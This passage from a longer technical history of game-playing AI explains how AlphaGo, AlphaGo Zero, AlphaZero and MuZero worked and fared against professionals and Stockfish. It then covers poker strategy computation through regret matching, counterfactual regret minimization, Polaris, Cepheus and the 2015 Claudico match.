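where n counts how often it has tried the move, N counts its visits to the position, and the constant c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for moves the program has rarely tried, so they get another chance.

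In the example with ten replies, the simulations soon concentrate on the reply that saves the group, because it gives your opponent the best results. Your move's average then falls from 90% toward zero. With enough simulations, the method chooses the same move as minimax, but without an evaluation function. Like Shannon's type B strategy, it spends most of its time on promising lines.

Programs improved quickly, as their results in handicap games show. In these games, the weaker player starts with extra stones, each worth roughly one amateur rank. Amateur dan ranks go up to about 7, and professionals have a separate scale up to 9 dan. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* lists the main results. MogoTW won a game with seven extra stones in 2010. In 2012, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya with five stones and then with four. In 2014, Coulom's program Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match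 without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match.

Progress against professionals then slowed. At an annual event in Tokyo, the year's best programs played a leading professional. Between 2013 and 2015, they won three of five games with four extra stones. Crazy Stone lost the only game with three extra stones, in 2015. Six games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best programs of early 2015 were still about four stones weaker than a top professional.

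### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined tree search with deep neural networks of the kind that had recently transformed image recognition. Such a network processes the board as a 19-by-19 picture through many layers, each of which detects patterns in the previous layer's output. Earlier Go networks were usually small, with a single hidden layer. In late 2014, groups at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh independently found that much deeper networks predicted experts' moves far better.

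AlphaGo's first component was a policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. Each position was labelled with the move the human chose. The network's input was 48 grids that marked the stones and other features, such as how many empty points each group had next to it and whether a ladder would work. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, it predicted the human move 57% of the time in games not used in training, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

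The team also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It recognised local patterns and predicted only 24% of human moves, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the full network.

The team then improved the policy network through self-play, rewarding moves that led to wins rather than moves that experts often chose. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the network could win 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. It did so without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

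The third component was a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained one on positions from complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each, which almost eliminated the gap between the two errors. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

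Monte Carlo tree search combined these components. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √ΣN / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the sum of N over all the moves in that position. AlphaGo used 5 for the constant c.

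Suppose a position has two sensible moves. Experts nearly always play A, but after 100 simulations B has the better results:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network's probability, P | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Visits so far, N | 90 | 10 |
| Average result, Q | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Bonus, 5 · P · √100 / (1 + N) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The next simulation tries B. If it ends in a certain loss, B's average drops to 0.09 and its total to 0.51, and the search returns to A. If B's average instead stays at 0.20, B keeps receiving more than its original share of the simulations. The bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, and after about 6,400 simulations B has been tried more often than A. The policy network therefore guides the search at first, but its influence fades. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits may be luck.

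AlphaGo evaluated each new position at the edge of its search tree in two ways, with the value network and with one fast rollout, and averaged the results. This combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one method. The search also worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players consider a wider range of good moves, while self-play had taught the network to concentrate on a single best one.

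Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave Crazy Stone and Zen four extra stones, it won 77% and 86% of games respectively. Those programs needed about four stones against top professionals, so AlphaGo appeared to have reached the professionals' level. But strength against programs does not always carry over to people, so DeepMind arranged a match against a human player.

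### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the previous three European championships. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played ten games in London against a version of AlphaGo that ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Five were formal games with an hour per player, and AlphaGo won them all. The other five were informal games with 30 seconds per move, and Fan won two. He had chosen the conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

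No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its policy network selected which ones to examine. But Fan was far from the top of the professional game, and he beat the program in two fast games.

### Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles, agreed to play five games against AlphaGo in Seoul for a prize of $1 million. Demis Hassabis (2016), DeepMind's chief executive, gives the conditions and a running account of the match in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. White received 7.5 points to compensate for moving second.

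The AlphaGo that played Lee was stronger than the version that beat Fan. DeepMind had enlarged both networks and trained the value network on games played by the full program, using search, rather than by the policy network alone. The new version rated about 600 Elo points higher in DeepMind's later tests, though ratings based on games between related programs can exaggerate progress against other opponents.

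On 9 March AlphaGo won a close first game full of fighting. Lee had attacked early to unsettle the program. The next day he tried to play safely.

The second game became famous for move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, turned from a group at the bottom of the board to the right side, where it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a lone white stone. Players call this a shoulder hit. Beginners learn not to play it that far from the edge, because the opponent can take solid territory underneath. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report in which Fan Hui, who was watching, said, "It's not a human move."

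According to Google, AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. With a P that small, an untried move gets a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations, and the first visit halves it. The search could therefore select the move only if its Q was very high. Bailey makes the same point in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* AlphaGo chose the move because a high Q outweighed the low P it had learned from human players. This version had still started from 160,000 human games, so Fan's later description of its decisions, on a Google Arts & Culture page, as free of the tradition and teaching of human play goes too far.

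Lee said that move 37 changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had regarded as merely a machine that calculated probabilities. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." The page also calls the move pivotal and says it helped to win the game. The move was original and good, but nobody has shown that it decided the game. *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016), a blog post from the day after the game, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. Lee later ran short of time and resigned after move 211, a loss that the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed on mistakes Lee made in overtime.

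AlphaGo won the third game on 12 March, and with it the match. Lee had started a large ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing the same point and must make threats elsewhere between captures. AlphaGo won the fight with more than eight minutes left on its clock, although some people had thought the program might handle such fights badly.

In the fourth game Lee had White and let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre. At move 78 he wedged a stone between two of Black's. Google put the probability of this move at one in 10,000 as well. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, its position collapsed, and it resigned after move 180. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the value network had given AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that the estimate dropped sharply only around move 87.

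The search rule may explain this. AlphaGo used the same policy network to predict its opponent's moves, so a reply to which the network assigned a very low probability got few simulations. The program could easily miss the lines that made Lee's move work. The search had overcome a low probability in time on move 37, but apparently not here. DeepMind did not publish a full record of either search, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

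AlphaGo won the fifth game on 15 March after 280 moves, for a final score of 4–1. Commentators disagreed throughout about who was ahead.

The score alone is weaker evidence than the publicity suggested, because two equal players would produce a result at least that one-sided 37.5% of the time. The match did show how far AlphaGo had moved ahead of other programs. Eight days later, according to the match list at computer-go.info, Zen played the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi in Tokyo and won with three extra stones. In June, Crazy Stone lost a game without a handicap to a 3-dan professional.

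### Ke Jie and the 60 online games

Better evidence came around the following New Year, when a new version called AlphaGo Master played leading professionals in fast online games under an anonymous account. It won 60 and lost none. Equal players would produce such a score about once in 600 quadrillion attempts, so luck can't explain the result, though short time limits favour a machine.

In May 2017 Master played three long games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, at the Future of Go Summit in China (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo*). It won all three, the first by only half a point. The small margin doesn't mean that Ke nearly won, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, as Hassabis explained after the game (Slashdot, *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*). When such a program is ahead, it will give up ten points to remove a small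 risk.

Early 2017 is a better date than March 2016 for when a machine became superhuman at Go, because of Master's combined record. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition. Lee retired in 2019, and according to Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance against AI*, he said that with AI in the game, "I'm not at the top even if I become the number one". In the 2020s, people found ways to defeat some of the strongest Go programs despite their superhuman play.

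### AlphaGo Zero

The programs that beat Fan, Lee and Ke had all started from human games. In October 2017 DeepMind described a successor that had not. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed three things from AlphaGo:

- AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game. It began with random weights and played random moves.
- Its input was only the position of the stones, now and in the recent past. The grids that counted neighbouring empty points and identified ladders were gone.
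- It did no rollouts. A single network now produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the search relied on it entirely.

TD-Gammon had also started from random weights, but it chose its training moves without a deep search. AlphaGo Zero used deep search during training. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 20%. The program then runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, visiting A 400 times and B 1,000 times. Because the search looks ahead, its visit counts usually point to better moves than the network's initial probabilities. The program therefore adjusts the network to give B a higher probability next time. A better network makes the next search stronger, and that search provides better training targets for the network.

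For each position, training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares v, the network's estimate of the game's result, with z, the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). If the network estimated 0.3 and the player won, this term is 0.7², or 0.49. The second term compares the network's probability for each move, pₐ, with πₐ, the share of the search's visits that went to that move. The last term keeps the weights θ small, so that the network does not memorise its training games.

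Tesauro had thought that dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into new positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero supplied its own randomness. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose moves with probability proportional to how often its search had visited them, instead of always playing the most-visited one. It also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of every search. To keep a bad update from spoiling later training games, the team tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the new network won more than 55%.

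After three hours of training, the program played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, it had learned to judge which groups live and which die. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own variations. It learned ladders, one of the first things a human player learns, only much later.

Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days on 4.9 million games, DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions used in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent had 48. A second, larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat Master 89–11.

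The 100–0 score doesn't show how much of this improvement came from giving up human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, a newer kind of network layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Master is a closer comparison because it had the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and the rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's win over Master therefore shows that a program can do without all three, but not how much any one of them held Master back.

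Another test showed that agreement with human experts was no longer a good measure of strength. The team trained the new design only to imitate human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of self-play.

AlphaGo Zero still depended on some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the complete rules, which the search used to work out the position each move would produce. They also matched the network's structure to the board's grid and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play. This is far less than a human teacher would provide, but the method requires a game whose rules a computer can simulate millions of times.

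Search also remained important. The network from the 40-day run rated 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan.

### AlphaZero and the dispute over Stockfish

Go suits neural networks because its rules are the same all over the board. Chess suits them less well, because pawns move only forward, queens can cross the board in one move, and many games are draws. Programs using alpha-beta search had dominated chess for about forty years, and those using Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

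The program, AlphaZero, dropped the assumption about rotations and reflections, which is false in chess, and predicted an average result so that draws could count. Instead of using the 400-game tests, it continuously updated a single network. Each of the three games had its own network, but all the settings except the amount of random noise were the same.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
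|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

News reports concentrated on chess, in which AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training. During that time, 5,000 TPUs were generating training games in parallel, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

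AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggested why the slower search could win. A neural network judges positions better than a hand-made formula but occasionally makes large errors. Minimax picks the extreme score at each step, so one position that the network badly overrates can determine the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's selective search with the one Shannon had proposed in 1950.

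Chess programmers soon objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the settings made the result hard to interpret. Each side had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into having the program decide when to spend more time on a move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, many more than its developers had tested thoroughly, with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. The version used, Stockfish 8, was also a year old, and newer versions were stronger.

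Others pointed out that Stockfish had played without its usual opening book, and that the two programs' hardware was too different for anyone to say what equal conditions would be. DeepMind had held the match privately and released only ten of the 100 games, so outsiders could not check the rest.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of AlphaZero's lead than on its existence. An opening book or more memory might have spared Stockfish some losses, but it had not won any games. AlphaZero's 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and better settings for Stockfish could plausibly have removed a good part of that.

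DeepMind reported a new match of 1,000 games in its final paper, published in Science in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish now ran on 44 processor cores, as in the main computer chess championship, with 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and a full set of endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57.5%. That is a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the earlier figure. The critics had been right to distrust the first margin, though one can't attribute the whole change to fairer settings because the time limits differed too.

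The paper reported further matches that addressed other objections. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it won matches that began from the championship's set opening positions. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero had also improved at Go, but its training took 13 days, according to Popular Science, compared with 34 hours in the first version.

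The new match couldn't settle the question of hardware, since TPUs and ordinary processors do different kinds of work. DeepMind also never released AlphaZero, so nobody else could test it. But volunteers built an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, from the published description. In 2019 it narrowly beat Stockfish in the 100-game final of the championship, which outsiders organised and anyone could watch. The next year, Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions but kept alpha-beta search, and the program regained the lead. The lasting advantage in chess therefore came from learned evaluation, and alpha-beta search remained competitive when combined with it.

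### MuZero

AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement with a program called MuZero. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, a second predicts how those numbers change after a possible move, and a third uses them to estimate the best next move and the likely winner. The search runs entirely on these predictions. The numbers have to give accurate estimates, but they don't have to describe an actual board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, where a program isn't given the rules and must work from the picture on the screen. In the board games, MuZero still relied on the real rules for a list of legal moves in the current position and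 to decide who had won each training game. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the method does not directly address games with hidden information.

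## 2007 to 2015: Computing a strategy when cards are hidden

### Why ordinary search fails

A chess or checkers program can find the best move from the position on the board alone, which is why Schaeffer's team could solve checkers in parts, starting with the endings. In poker, the best way to continue from a given point depends on what the players would have done with other cards, so a program can't solve positions one at a time.

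In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a very small game. Ann flips a coin and looks at it without showing Bob. She can then sell the coin or play it. Selling earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. If she plays, Bob guesses how it landed. He pays her $1 if he is wrong, and she pays him $1 if he is right.

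Suppose Ann plays. If Bob considers only the rest of the game, he might guess heads half the time and tails half the time. Playing then earns Ann nothing on average, so she sells when she has heads, plays when she has tails, and makes an average of 25 cents per game. If Bob always guesses heads, the same strategy earns her 75 cents. Bob's best strategy is to guess tails three-quarters of the time. Playing heads then earns Ann 50 cents on average, and playing tails costs her 50 cents. She would get the same amounts by selling, so she breaks even over many games.

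If the two prices are swapped, so that selling tails earns Ann 50 cents and selling heads costs her 50 cents, Bob should guess heads three-quarters of the time. The guessing part of the game is the same, but the prices of the sale Ann decided against have changed, and a search that starts from Bob's turn doesn't include them.

### How often to bluff

Bowling and colleagues note that Émile Borel and John von Neumann studied poker in their early work on game theory because they wanted to describe bluffing mathematically. A simplified last betting round can show how the calculation works.

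The pot holds 1 unit. Ann's hand is either unbeatable or worthless, with equal probability, and Bob has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet 1 unit or check. If she checks, they compare hands without further betting. If she bets, Bob can call by matching the bet, or fold and give up the pot.

By calling, Bob risks 1 unit to win 2, the pot and Ann's bet. If a fraction b of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him

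2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1

on average, and folding earns him nothing. If more than a third of her bets are bluffs, he should always call, and if fewer are, he should always fold. At exactly a third, he is indifferent and has no way to take advantage of her.

When Ann's hand is worthless, checking earns her nothing. A bluff wins 1 unit if Bob folds and loses 1 if he calls. If he calls a fraction c of the time, bluffing earns her an average of (1 − c) − c, or 1 − 2c. That is zero when c is one half, so Bob should call half the time.

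Ann therefore bets every unbeatable hand and half of her worthless ones, which makes a third of her bets bluffs. Her unbeatable hands earn 1.5 units on average, because they always win the pot and Bob calls half the time. Her worthless hands earn nothing on average, so her overall average is 0.75. If she never bluffed, Bob would fold whenever she bet, and she would average only 0.5. If she bluffed with every worthless hand, Bob would always call, and she would again average 0.5. Bluffing the right amount raises her average only because it gets Bob to call some of her good hands.

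The answer depends on the size of the bet. For a bet of s times the pot, the same steps show that a fraction s/(1 + 2s) of the bets should be bluffs and that Bob should call 1/(1 + s) of the time. With a bet of half the pot, a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and Bob should call two-thirds of the time.

### Regret matching

Real poker has too many of these frequencies to work out by hand, and each depends on the others. Regret matching finds them through repeated play. After each round, a player calculates how much better or worse each option would have done than the one chosen. This difference is the option's regret, and the player keeps a running total for each option. In the next round, the player chooses each option with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses at random.

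Here are four rounds of rock-paper-scissors from Ann's side, with a stake of 1:

| Round | Ann | Bob | Total regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Ann's next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 3, 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |

In round 1 Ann plays rock and loses 1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In round 4 she wins with rock. Paper would have lost, which is 2 worse, so paper's total regret falls from 3 to 1.

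Ann's probabilities vary widely from round to round, and some are easy to exploit. In round 2 she never plays rock, so an opponent who knew this could play rock and win a third of a stake on average. With her round 5 probabilities, she would lose a sixth of a stake to the best reply. But her average probabilities over all five rounds are 27% rock, 33% paper and 40% scissors, and with these she would lose only a fifteenth. If both players keep using regret matching, their averages approach the equilibrium of one-third for each move.

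### Counterfactual regret minimization

A poker player could in theory keep a regret total for every complete plan, which specifies an action for every information set, but there are far too many plans to track. Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck, has only 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ plans.

In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR divides the problem by applying regret matching separately in each information set. The program plays both sides. In each iteration, it calculates what every action would earn on average if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies. It then updates the regrets and uses them to calculate new strategies.

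Suppose in one information set, folding loses 2 chips on average, calling wins 1 and raising wins 3, and the player currently chooses each a third of the time. The current strategy earns two-thirds of a chip on average, so the regrets are −2.67 for folding, 0.33 for calling and 2.33 for raising. If this were the first iteration, the player would next call an eighth of the time and raise seven-eighths of the time.

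Before adding these regrets to the totals, the program multiplies them by the probability of reaching this information set if the player had tried to reach it. This probability includes the luck of the cards and the opponent's choices but leaves out the player's own earlier choices, which is what makes the regret "counterfactual". Suppose the current strategy always folds a certain hand at the start. If the player's own choices counted, the regrets for every later decision with that hand would be multiplied by zero. The program would never learn to play the hand well and might never discover that folding it was a mistake.

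Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets in each information set, so it is enough to reduce the regret in each set independently. Their upper limit on the average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the limit takes four times as many iterations.

The guarantee applies to the average strategy, not the latest one. Low regret means that no fixed plan would have done much better against everything the opponent did. Averaged over the iterations, a fixed plan's result against all those strategies is the same as its result against the opponent's average strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from the average strategies, so those strategies are close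 to a Nash equilibrium.

This guarantee fails with three or more players, where even an exact equilibrium protects a player much less. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing tails. But if you choose heads while the others choose tails, you lose every time, even though each of you is following an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a game between two players with opposed interests.

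### Abstraction and its errors

Heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets. That was far too many for the computers of 2007, so researchers solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, and used its strategy in the real game. An abstraction treats similar hands as identical. In no-limit games it also allows only a few bet sizes, and the program has to treat any other bet as one of those.

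Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten equal groups, or buckets, in each of the four betting rounds. They ranked the hands by the average square of their chance of winning once all the cards were out. Squaring favours hands that later cards will make clearly strong or clearly weak. A hand that will always have a 50% chance scores 0.25, while one equally likely to end up with a 90% or a 10% chance scores 0.41. The buckets reduced the game to 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability was only 2.2 mbb/hand.

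That figure applied only inside the simplified game, where the opponent also had to treat all the hands in a bucket alike, a restriction real opponents don't face. Researchers assumed that finer abstractions would bring the strategy closer to equilibrium in the real game, but Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, found counterexamples in Leduc hold'em. When neither player in the abstraction could tell jacks from queens, the first player's strategy had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand in the full game. When they let the first player distinguish all the cards and left the opponent's abstraction unchanged, exploitability rose to 349. The first player's strategy had adapted to an opponent who couldn't tell jacks from queens, so it did badly against one who could.

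Waugh and colleagues also proved that refining a player's abstraction can't do this kind of harm if the opponent plays the full, unabstracted game. But solving a game with even one unrestricted player was usually impractical.

The problem was less serious in hold'em than in these small examples. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that larger abstractions of the same kind consistently gave less exploitable strategies. Overfitting was harder to avoid. When CFR ran for longer on a fixed abstraction, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose. The strategy was fitting itself to the simplifications, much as AlphaGo's early value network had memorised its training games.

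### Polaris against professionals, 2007 and 2008

The Alberta group used CFR to build Polaris, which played limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in July 2007. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* gives the stakes as $50,000. The organisers used a duplicate format to reduce the effect of luck. Laak and Eslami played separate copies of Polaris in different rooms, and the cards Laak received went to Polaris in the other room. Each of the four sessions had 500 hands per room, and a combined lead of 25 small bets or less counted as a draw.

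The humans won two sessions, lost one and drew one. According to the University of Alberta, they finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands with a $10 small bet. That is about 10 mbb/hand, which doesn't show which side was better, because luck alone would typically move the result of a match this long by about 40 mbb/hand, by Johanson's estimate of the spread in duplicate poker. In the session Polaris won, it used a deliberately over-aggressive strategy, which Laak and Eslami found harder to play against than its equilibrium strategy.

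For the rematch in July 2008, Polaris switched among five strategies, one close to equilibrium in its abstraction and four more aggressive. It faced seven professionals, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many of his peers considered the best heads-up limit player in the world. Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. The University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* points out that one of the losses, by 25.5 small bets, was by the narrowest possible margin. In another match, Mark Newhouse won 251.5 small bets while IJay Palansky, with the opposite cards, lost 307.5, and either result would have looked like a rout without the duplicate format.

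Ho reports in *U of A computer wins poker competition* that Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, said after the match that there was "no question" Polaris played at the level of the best humans. The score alone is weak support for this. Polaris won by 195 small bets over 6,000 hands, or about 33 mbb/hand, and two equally strong sides would finish at least that far apart about a third of the time.

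Johanson, who had worked on Polaris, later reanalysed both matches with a method that removes more of the luck. Because the researchers knew the program's strategy, they could estimate how it would have done with other cards that it might have played the same way. This analysis put Polaris ahead in all four sessions of 2007 and in four of the five 2008 matches with usable records. In each year, three of those leads were statistically significant. Polaris was therefore probably the better player in both years, even though it lost in one of them.

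### Measuring exploitability

Nobody yet knew how badly Polaris could lose to a perfect opponent. Finding out requires computing a best response, the strategy that wins the most against a given strategy. The obvious method visits every state of the game, and limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ of them. At three billion a second, that would take about ten years.

In 2011 Johanson and three colleagues published a shortcut. They grouped the states that look the same to a spectator who sees the bets and the shared cards but neither player's hand. For each group, a program can calculate once how likely the tested player is to hold each hand, then reuse those probabilities for every hand the opponent might hold. Combined with faster ways of comparing hands and treating equivalent suits alike, this reduced the job to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72. The shortcut depends on hold'em having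 only 1,326 possible two-card hands, whereas a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*).

A perfect opponent could have won between 227 and 264 mbb/hand against the five strategies Polaris used in 2008, roughly five times the edge professionals aim for. By comparison, such an opponent would win 1,163 mbb/hand against a player who always calls and 3,698 against one who always raises. Polaris had beaten strong humans because they could not find its weaknesses in a few hundred hands.

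Measuring exploitability also revealed differences that were not apparent from match results. In the 2010 computer competition, the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat one of Alberta's entries by only about 3 mbb/hand, yet Rockhopper was exploitable for 300 mbb/hand and the Alberta program for 135.

### Cepheus and the solution of limit hold'em

Abstraction seemed unlikely to produce a nearly perfect strategy. Johanson's group estimated that an abstraction would have to be about as large as the game itself to reduce exploitability to 1 mbb/hand. They therefore decided to solve the real game, using CFR+, a version of CFR devised by the Finnish programmer Oskari Tammelin.

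In ordinary CFR, an action that does badly early can build up a large negative regret. If its total is −50, it must make up all 50 before the program tries it again, even if it has become the best choice. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, so the program returns to an action as soon as it proves useful. CFR+ also updates the whole game in each iteration, whereas earlier versions usually sampled a small part. The group kept the final strategy instead of the average, which was more exploitable in this case.

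Treating equivalent suits alike left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. Uncompressed, the regrets and the strategy would have taken up hundreds of terabytes, but Tammelin's compression method reduced this to about 11. The group divided the game into 110,565 parts and ran 1,579 iterations on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The calculation took 68.5 days, or about 900 years on a single core.

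A perfect opponent would beat the resulting program, Cepheus, by only 0.986 big blinds per thousand hands on average. Bowling and colleagues announced the result in Science in January 2015 as the first solution of a nontrivial hidden-information game that people play competitively.

The solution is only approximate, but its developers judged it close enough using a test based on a lifetime of play. At their assumed pace, seventy years of play comes to about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the average result over that lifetime would still have a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. An opponent with an edge of up to 1.64 times that amount, or 1.05 mbb/hand, would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing no better than even. Even an opponent who knew Cepheus's whole strategy and never made a mistake would have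 an edge just under this limit.

The solution also settled some arguments among players. It proved that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand. It supported the usual advice that the dealer should open with a raise instead of a call, since Cepheus opens with a call only 0.06% of the time. But Cepheus plays more weak hands against a dealer's raise than most people do, and as the dealer it almost never makes the last permitted raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces.

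Bowling and colleagues then used Cepheus to test older programs, most of them in matches of two million hands. All the programs in this table came from Alberta, and the figures are in mbb/hand:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

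Hyperborean 2009 was almost twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but lost less to Cepheus. An equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so even a very exploitable program can lose to it slowly.

People did worse than the programs. Visitors to the Cepheus website played more than 3.5 million hands and lost about 170 mbb/hand on average. To separate skill from luck, the researchers ranked regular visitors on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/hand. These were volunteers rather than selected professionals, but the case for Cepheus depends on its exploitability, which limits how much any opponent can win.

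The same approach could not solve no-limit hold'em. Johanson calculated that just storing a complete strategy, at one byte per action, would take 5 × 10¹³⁵ yottabytes (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

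## 2015 to 2019: No-limit poker against professionals

### Claudico, 2015

From 24 April to 8 May 2015, four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em played a program called Claudico at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les played 20,000 hands each. Several of Polk's peers ranked him first in the world. Together the four finished 732,713 chips ahead, which, with a big blind of 100 chips, is 91.6 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand).

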